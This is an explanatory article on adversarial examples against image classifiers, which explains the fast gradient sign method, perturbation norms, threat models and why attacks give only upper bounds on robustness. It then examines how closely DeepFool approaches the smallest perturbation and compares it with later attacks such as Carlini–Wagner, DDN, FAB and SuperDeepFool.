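# Adversarial examples against image classifiers: DeepFool, the one-pixel attack, and how far published robustness numbers can be trusted

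## What is an adversarial example, and what does a robustness number measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the alteration, called the perturbation, is often too faint for a person to see. Researchers look for such images partly for security, since a network may be used to read road signs or screen uploads, and partly because the errors are so unlike human ones.

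Attack papers present methods for finding adversarial examples and report how often the methods succeed, or how small a change to the image they need. Defence papers present models built to resist such attacks, and report how often the attacks fail.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a vector of h·w brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its vector has 3·h·w values. Papers usually scale each value to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255.

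Three datasets recur throughout the literature. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels (784 values). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values). ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, and papers mostly use it with 1,000 classes. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples* that most attack papers test on only part of ImageNet because it is so large.

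The network turns the image into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest score, so an attacker succeeds by raising any wrong class's logit above the correct class's logit.

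Most attacks use a gradient to decide how to change the image. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which is high when the network gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ. It has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, also computes this one.

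### How the phenomenon came to light

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013, two groups with different aims introduced gradient-based attacks on more complex classifiers.

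Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), working on security, altered inputs by following the gradient of a classifier's score downhill while staying within a set distance of the starting point. Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first appeared in 2013. They altered a handwritten 3 so that the classifier labelled it a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, assuming an attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

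The other group wanted to know what deep networks had learned. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used an approximate optimiser. They expected to see visible changes to the objects or the background, according to Biggio and Roli. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible for every image they tried on every network. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

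These adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy far more than random noise did. On MNIST, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

### The fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation that led to an attack that needed much less computation. It starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no input value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by changing every value by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so η = ε·sign(w). With n values and an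 average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

If ε is 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels, and the average weight is 0.1, each value contributes only 0.001. These contributions add up to 0.78 across the 784 values of an MNIST image, 3.07 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 150 across a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, even though each value changes by the same amount in all three images. A shift of 3.07 in the gap between two logits multiplies the odds between their classes by more than 20. Random noise of the same size is a poor attack because the changes mostly cancel out. On the CIFAR-10 image, it would typically move the score by about 0.06.

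Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that they behave almost linearly in the neighbourhood of an image, because their designers choose components that make training easy. The gradient can then stand in for the weights:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient computation per image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. That ε is a quarter of the brightness range, so the change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

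*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The two points lay in different linear regions of the network, and the line between them crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction did. This contradicts the assumption of local linearity in the explanation of the attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. The sum of many small effects may still be a fair account of why a single step works so often, because a function can bend many times and still rise steadily.

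The method is a weak test of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and the error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The corresponding accuracy of 82.1% measures resistance to one quick attack rather than robustness in general. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019) warn that the method was never meant for testing defences, and that many defences that stop it almost perfectly may still fail against other attacks.

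### How large is a perturbation?

A norm assigns a size to a vector. A colour image of two pixels has six values, and a perturbation that raises the first pixel's red by 0.3, lowers its blue by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone is the vector δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0). The four common norms measure it as follows.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries changed | 2 |
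| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

The ℓ0 row depends on whether we count entries or pixels, because the two changed entries belong to the same pixel. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. A one-pixel change can therefore alter up to three values, as it does in the one-pixel attack.

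Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Turning one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image from black to white changes three values by 1 each, for an ℓ2 size of 1.73. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255, a common limit in work on defences, gives nearly the same ℓ2 size, 1.74. But the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger in ℓ∞, and it is far smaller in ℓ0 because it affects 1 pixel instead of 1,024. Carlini and Wagner note that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Sizes also depend on the brightness scale and the dimensions of the image, so a distance measured on MNIST does not carry over to ImageNet.

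### Threat models

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which specifies the attacks the classifier is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, uses the same three categories, along with others such as the stage at which the attack takes place.

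An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so untargeted success rates are higher on the same images. Targeted rates also depend on how the target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest wrong label and the hardest.

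Researchers usually define an attacker's capabilities with a norm and a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed under that norm. Without a limit, the problem is trivial because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the winning label. Some black-box attackers build a substitute model and attack that, relying on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between networks, which Szegedy and colleagues had already observed. For defences, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also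 withstands black-box attacks, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

### Two measures and the curve that joins them

Once the norm is fixed, there are two common ways to put a number on robustness. Robust accuracy fixes a budget ε and gives the share of test images that the model still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that budget. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

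robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) × number of images i for which C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every allowed δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The other measure fixes no budget. It asks how far each image lies from the nearest point that the model gets wrong:

d\*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which C(x + δ) ≠ y

An image that the model already mislabels has a distance of 0. Papers report the mean or median of these distances over the test set. In both formulas, x + δ must be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1.

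Each measure has its own kind of attack. Minimum-norm attacks, such as the one Szegedy and colleagues used and the later DeepFool, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Fixed-budget attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, look for any perturbation within ε that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues gave a security argument for the fixed budget in 2013. An example that barely crosses the boundary between two classes is easy to undo by shifting the boundary a little, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to make the model misclassify with high confidence.

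The two measures contain the same information, provided one has all the distances. An image survives a budget of ε exactly when its distance is greater than ε. Plotting the share of survivors against ε gives the robustness curve, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write as

ρ\*(ε) = (1/N) × number of images with d\*(x) > ε

For example, five images might have distances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, in units of 1/255. The height of the curve at a given budget is the robust accuracy. It starts at 80%, the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy with no attack), because the model already misclassifies one image. It falls to 40% at a budget of 2 and 0% at a budget of 8. The median distance, here 2, is the budget at which the curve drops below one half, and the mean distance, here 3, is the area under the curve. Scionis and colleagues stress that the curves of two models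 can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget.

An undefended network's accuracy falls steeply as the perturbation budget grows. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, listed an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Why an attack can only give an upper bound

Both definitions cover every allowed perturbation, and nobody can try them all. If each value of a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to eight levels in either direction, the number of possible perturbations has roughly 3,800 digits. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a failure, and draw conclusions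 from whether it finds one.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model, check the label and measure the perturbation. A failed attack may mean that none exists within the budget, or that the search missed one. The distance d(x) that an attack returns is therefore at least the true minimum distance. As a result, the measured curve lies on or above the true one, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

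If a model labels ten images correctly and a weak attack with a fixed perturbation budget fools it on three of them, its reported robust accuracy is 70%. If a stronger attack with the same budget then fools the same model on eight, the figure becomes 20%. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which may be 20%, 10% or 0%. If one of the weak attack's three images is not among the stronger attack's eight, the two attacks together fool the model on nine, and the bound drops to 10%. Adding another attack, even a weak one, can lower the bound but never raise it.

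In an example from RobustBench's documentation, one model scores 58.0% under a simple attack and 54.0% under a stronger one on the same images. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) found a much wider gap, of more than 22 percentage points, between a standard gradient attack and its own attack on one adversarially trained MNIST classifier. The paper labels its results as upper bounds.

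Researchers mistook an attack's failure for a classifier's robustness even before the work on deep networks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the detector's non-linearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, then evaded non-linear detectors with a gradient-based attack.

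A failed attack is some evidence that a model is robust if the attack would probably have succeeded on a weak model. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test based on this idea, in which the evaluator alters the defence so that adversarial examples certainly exist and checks whether the attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure against the original defence shouldn't be taken as evidence of robustness.

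Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robustness. Such proofs exist for some networks, mostly small ones or ones designed with the proof in mind. One five-layer network on the RobustBench list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 percentage points apart. The tradeoff for this certainty is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

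### Two senses of "overstated"

An attack paper's adversarial examples are genuine, since anyone can check them, but its summary of the results can make models look weaker than they are. One reason is the choice of which images to count. Suppose a model labels eight of ten images correctly and an attack changes the label of six of those eight. The success rate is 75% of the correctly labelled images, and robust accuracy is 20% of all ten. Counting the two original errors as successes would raise the success rate to 80%, even though the attack didn't cause those errors. A large budget, an easily fooled model or a free choice among target labels can also make a success rate look more alarming than it should.

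The headline robustness figure in a defence paper can make a model look stronger than it is, even when the author has counted every image correctly, because perturbations that the attack never tried might fool the model.

Attack papers can contain this second error too. If a paper reports the average distance found by its minimum-norm attack as a model's robustness, the model looks stronger than it is whenever the attack missed a nearer adversarial example.

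## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation?

DeepFool is an untargeted white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that changes an image's label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) developed it to measure the robustness of large networks. They considered the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues too slow for large datasets and the single step of the fast gradient sign method too coarse.

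### A straight boundary between two classes

The simplest case is a linear model with two classes. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, and the sign of the score determines the label. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so it reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and we want the shortest. The size of w·r is at most ‖w‖·‖r‖, and it reaches that limit only when r points along w or directly against it. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and the one with exactly that length is

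r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² is 25, so r = −0.8 × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. To bring the score to 0 by changing only one value, the first would have to change by 6.67 or the second by 5.

A score of exactly 0 puts the point on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across. In the example, this overshoot increases the perturbation's length to 4.08 and lowers the score to −0.4, which changes the label.

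### Several classes

If a model with more classes currently predicts class c, the boundary with a rival class k lies where the logits z_c and zₖ are equal. In a linear model, where wₖ is the weight vector of class k, that boundary is a hyperplane at a distance of

dₖ = (z_c − zₖ) / ‖wₖ − w_c‖

DeepFool computes the distance from the image to the hyperplane separating its current class from each other class, then moves the image straight to the nearest hyperplane. This may not be the one for the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a model labels an image "cat", with "dog" 2 points behind and "truck" 6 points behind. If the weight difference has length 1 for "dog" and 4 for "truck", dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 2 and 1.5, so DeepFool moves the image toward "truck".

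For a linear model, this procedure gives the exact minimum.

### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of a neural network are not flat, but near any given image the gradient supplies a linear approximation. With two classes,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·r

DeepFool approximates the classifier near x with the same linear model, using ∇f(x) in place of w, so the step is r = −f(x)·∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The approximation gets worse with distance from x, so the step may fall short of the true boundary or go past it. If the label has not changed, DeepFool computes the gradient at the new point and takes another step.

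For example, if f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, the boundary is a circle of radius 1. The starting point, again (3, 4), is 5 from the centre and so 4 from the circle. The score there is 24 and the gradient is (6, 8), so the first step is (−1.44, −1.92). This step has length 2.4 and leaves the point 1.6 from the circle. The next three steps reduce the distance to 0.49, 0.081 and 0.003.

For a network with many classes, the whole algorithm is as follows.

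1. Compute every class's logit, and the gradient of every logit, at the current image.
2. For each rival class, divide the gap between its logit and that of the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary between them.
3. Take the step that leads to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the label is still the original one, go back to the first step. Otherwise add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

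The nearest rival can change from one round to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports fewer than four for more recent networks.

Working implementations differ from the published algorithm. In the circle example, every step lands just outside the circle, so a program that waited for the label to change before applying the factor of 1.02 would in principle never finish. *deepfool.py*, a third-party implementation, applies the factor at every step, before it checks the label and computes the next gradient. In the example, it would stop after the fifth step with a perturbation of length 4.00.

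Each round needs one gradient per class, or 1,000 for an ImageNet network. By default, *deepfool.py* considers only the ten classes that score highest on the original image, and stops after 50 rounds. Ignoring the other 990 classes saves much time, but if one of them has the nearest boundary, the attack returns too large a distance. The attack library CleverHans makes the limits on classes and rounds adjustable, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

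The published algorithm does not keep pixel values within the valid range. A step can make a black pixel darker than black, which produces an invalid image. The distance DeepFool returns can therefore be slightly smaller than the true minimum over valid images.

### Newton's method, and why the answer may not be the shortest

Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 by following the tangent at the current point to where it reaches zero, then repeating from there. With one unknown, each step replaces x with x − f(x)/f′(x), and DeepFool takes the same step when an image has only one value. An image has thousands of values but there is still only one equation, so the tangent reaches zero along a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on that hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this two-class version is an existing technique, the normal flow method.

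The connection is useful because mathematicians have studied when the method works. Fassino and Torrente (2010), in *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points*, restate a classical theorem about its convergence. For a single equation, the steps converge to a point where the score is zero if the gradient changes gradually and stays clear of zero, and the starting score is small enough. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, show that convergence is very fast once the point is close to a solution. In the circle example, each remaining distance is eventually about half the square of the one before, so a distance of 0.003 shrinks to about 0.000005 in one step.

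A full Newton step can be far too long when it starts far from a solution. Its length is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, so the step is very large where the score is high and the gradient is close to zero. Polyak and Tremba take shortened steps until the score is low enough, whereas DeepFool always takes the full step. On a network with unusually small gradients, DeepFool could therefore step far past the nearest boundary and make the network seem more robust than it is.

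Even when the steps converge, they may not reach the nearest part of the boundary. Polyak and Tremba say they cannot guarantee that their own method finds the solution closest to the starting point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and say it may not find the optimal perturbation, though they believe its results are good approximations.

A simple example shows how DeepFool can miss the smallest perturbation. Let f(x) = x₂ − x₁², so that the boundary is a parabola, and start at (0, 1), inside the curve. The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool steps straight down to (0, 0), which is on the boundary at a distance of 1 from the start. The overshoot then carries the point across, and the attack succeeds. But the nearest boundary points are on the sides of the parabola, at about (0.71, 0.5) and (−0.71, 0.5), only 0.87 from the start. DeepFool's perturbation is therefore about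 15% too long even before the overshoot. The algorithm doesn't detect this, because it stops as soon as the label changes.

Taking several steps adds another source of error. Each step is the shortest route from the current point to the estimated boundary, but the goal is to minimize the distance from the original image. Short steps in different directions can end farther from that image than necessary.

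### Other norms

The same derivation works for other measures of size. For a linear model, the ℓp distance to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the ℓ∞ distance divides by the ℓ1 size of w, and the ℓ1 distance divides by its ℓ∞ size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula and the ℓ∞ version, and Polyak and Tremba also write out the ℓ1 step. In the first example, with w = (3, 4) and a score of 20, the three steps are as follows.

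| Norm | How the step changes the values | Step | Size in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | each in proportion to its weight | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | all by the same amount | (−2.86, −2.86) | 2.86 |
| ℓ1 | only the one with the largest weight | (0, −5) | 5 |

The ℓ∞ step has the same form as the fast gradient sign method, except that DeepFool calculates the step size for each image instead of having the user choose ε.

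### The robustness measure

To turn distances into a score for a whole network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the length of each perturbation by the length of its image and average over the test set:

ρ_adv = average of ‖r(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

A value of 0.02 means that the perturbations are on average 2% as long as the images. A higher value is supposed to mean a more robust network. Dividing by the length of the image gives the same result whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. It also makes the result depend on brightness, since the same perturbation counts for half as much on an image whose values are all twice as high.

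The measure also differs from the distance d\* defined earlier, which is 0 for any image the network already gets wrong. DeepFool looks for a perturbation that changes the network's own label, right or wrong, so a misclassified image still contributes a positive distance. CaffeNet, one of the networks in the paper, misclassifies 42.6% of its test images, so its average partly measures how large a perturbation DeepFool needs to change wrong labels.

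### The published distances and times

The paper tests six networks, two each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives each attack's estimate of ρ_adv and its running time per image. For ImageNet, the test images come from the validation set, and the paper has no results for the method of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
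|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | – |
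| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | – |

The times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration, and those for ImageNet from a GTX 750 Ti graphics card, so they are comparable only within a row.

DeepFool improves on the method of Szegedy and colleagues mainly in speed, running more than 30 times faster on all four networks. Its perturbations are also shorter, by only about 4% for Network in Network but by 23% for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Some of this difference in length may arise because Szegedy and colleagues' formulation requires pixel values to stay within the valid range and DeepFool's does not.

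The reported gap to the fast gradient sign method is much larger. DeepFool's perturbations are about 3.5 to 5 times shorter on the small images, 13 times shorter for CaffeNet and 25 times shorter for GoogLeNet. However, the comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage. That method has no rule for choosing ε, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one value for all the images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. Suppose ten images need an ε of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The reported average is then 9, although the images need only 5.5 on average. The average also includes the 10% of images on which the attack failed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that on some datasets the method could not fool the network on every image, however large they made ε.

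Measuring perturbations in ℓ2 also puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, which suits ℓ∞ but increases the ℓ2 norm by changing pixels that hardly affect the score. The DeepFool paper also compares the two attacks in ℓ∞, using DeepFool's ℓ∞ version and dividing each perturbation's ℓ∞ norm by the largest value in the image.

| Network | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Fast gradient sign, ℓ∞ |
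|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 |

DeepFool still does better on every network, but its advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.9 to 3, and the 90% rule still inflates the other method's figures. A single step of one fixed size therefore greatly overstates the distance to the boundary, and the factor of 25 for GoogLeNet is not a fair measure of how much better DeepFool's directions are.

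### What "1000 times smaller" means

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that a perturbation 1000 times smaller than the image, measured by ℓ2 length, is enough to fool state-of-the-art networks. That figure is right only to the nearest power of ten. The average perturbation they measured is about 1/500 as long as the image for GoogLeNet (a ratio of 0.0019) and about 1/370 for CaffeNet.

To express these ratios as changes in brightness, we need the length of a typical image. *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) gives average lengths of 7,381 for CIFAR-10 and 50,135 for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 255. A ratio of 0.0019 on ImageNet is therefore a perturbation of length 95. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, it would change each by about a quarter of a brightness level. A ratio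 of 1/1000 would change each by about an eighth of a level. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of 0.023 for Network in Network corresponds to about 3 levels per value, and the fast gradient sign method's ratio of 0.12 corresponds to about 16.

An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so it can't record a change of a quarter of a level. If the perturbation were spread evenly, saving the altered image would round every value back to the original and erase the attack. Real perturbations are uneven, and the larger changes would survive rounding. But the distance for GoogLeNet was measured using decimal values fed directly into the network, so it doesn't establish that a saved photograph with so small a change would fool it.

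These conversions also assume that the lengths are measured in ordinary pixel values. Networks usually receive pre-processed images, often with the average training image subtracted, which shortens the image vector. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) follow DeepFool's choice of pre-processing software in *deepdefense.pytorch*, the code for a later defence, and divide by the length of the pre-processed image. If subtracting the average halved the length of an ImageNet image, the same ratio of 0.0019 would mean a change of about an eighth of a level per value instead of a quarter.

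## How close does DeepFool come to the smallest perturbation?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented DeepFool as a way to "reliably quantify" the robustness of deep networks. Any distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the claim depends on how far these distances exceed that minimum. Later researchers tested this by building attacks that look for nearer adversarial examples on the same images, and by computing the exact minimum on very small networks.

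It also matters whether the error is constant. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, point out that an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one for many purposes, because anyone could correct the result. It would also rank networks in the right order. If the error varies from network to network, the result can't be corrected this way and the ranking may be wrong.

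### Two ways to end up too far away

Suppose an image has two values, x and y, and the classifier's score is f(x, y) = x²/4 + y² − 1. The boundary is then an ellipse. At the starting point (1, 0.5), inside the ellipse, the score is −0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 1), so DeepFool's first step is (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447. At the new point, (1.2, 0.9), the score is 0.17, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. But the nearest boundary point is at about (1.11, 0.83), which is 0.350 from the start. DeepFool overstates the distance by 28%, or by 30% after it multiplies the perturbation by 1.02.

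Nearly all of this error comes from overshooting. The step crosses the ellipse after 0.353, so moving back along the same line to the boundary would leave an error of less than 1%. In the earlier parabola example, by contrast, DeepFool landed exactly on the boundary, but on the wrong part of it.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who include one of DeepFool's authors, looked for both faults in networks trained on CIFAR-10. To detect overshooting, they shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 images and checked whether they still fooled the network. A perturbation that ends on the boundary should fail as soon as it is shortened. On the moderately sized ResNet-18, the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, which suggests an overshoot of roughly a tenth.

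Their test of direction relies on the fact that the shortest route from a point to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, because otherwise sliding the endpoint along the boundary would shorten the route. The gradient is also at right angles to the boundary, so the smallest perturbation should point the same way as the gradient at the altered image, and the cosine of the angle between them should be close to 1. For DeepFool, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WideResNet-28-10. The ResNet-18 figure corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, which means the perturbations ran almost parallel to the local boundary.

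### Four attacks that look further

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2016, keeps the distance from the original image in view throughout the search. For a target label t it minimises

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′), where g(x′) = max(largest other logit − z_t, 0)

The first term is the distance from the original image x to the altered image x′. The second is a penalty, g, that shrinks as the target's logit approaches the largest of the others and is 0 once the target's logit is the largest. For example, if the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the third class is the target, g is 3. When g reaches 0, the optimiser has only the distance left to minimise, so it moves the image back toward the original until g rises above 0 again. This attack therefore keeps shortening the perturbation after its first success, which is where DeepFool stops.

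The weight c is hard to choose. If it is too small, the optimiser stays near the original image and never reaches the target label. If it is too large, the optimiser does little to keep the perturbation small. The attack therefore repeats the whole optimisation with different values of c, which makes it very slow.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), from 2019, does not use c. At each step it uses the gradient only to choose a direction, and sets the length of the perturbation separately. DDN shortens the perturbation slightly if the current image fools the network, and lengthens it otherwise. The image moves back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves, and the attack keeps the shortest successful perturbation.

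Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), from 2020, is closer to DeepFool. It uses the same linear approximation of the boundary, with three changes. It keeps pixel values within the valid range when it calculates the step, pulls each new point toward the original image to counter sideways drift, and moves part of the way back after a success and continues instead of stopping.

SuperDeepFool, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a single operation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w at the point it has reached, and keeps only the part of the perturbation r that lies along w:

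r ← (r·w / ‖w‖²)·w

If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, the procedure starts another round from there.

In the ellipse example, this replaces the step (0.2, 0.4) with (0.14, 0.42). The new direction is almost exactly right, since it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.350. But the new point is still outside the ellipse, so the published algorithm stops there, with a perturbation of length 0.443. In the parabola example it changes nothing, because DeepFool's step already meets the boundary at a right angle. The shortest perturbation must do so, but longer ones can too.

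SuperDeepFool does much better on real networks, where direction is the main problem. On ResNet-18 it raised the cosine from 0.14 to 0.72. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance each attack found in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' experiments, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
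|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool's median is 2.9 times SuperDeepFool's in the first column, 3.4 times in the second and 1.7 times in the third. An overshoot of a tenth cannot explain these gaps, so most of the error must come from the direction of the perturbation. On another CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, the factor is only 1.5 (0.15 against 0.10). On an MNIST network trained to be robust, it is 3.9 (5.31 against 1.37), and DeepFool failed on 6.6% of the images. The attacks that need more computation also did poorly on that network, with FAB reaching a median of 3.34 and Carlini–Wagner succeeding on fewer than 5% of the images.

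DeepFool's error is therefore sizeable and varies between networks, which affects comparisons between them. The adversarially trained ImageNet network is 4.4 times as robust as the undefended one by DeepFool's distances, but 8.9 times as robust by those of SuperDeepFool, the better attack. DeepFool overstates the robustness of both networks, but more so for the undefended one, so the defence looks about half as effective as it does under SuperDeepFool.

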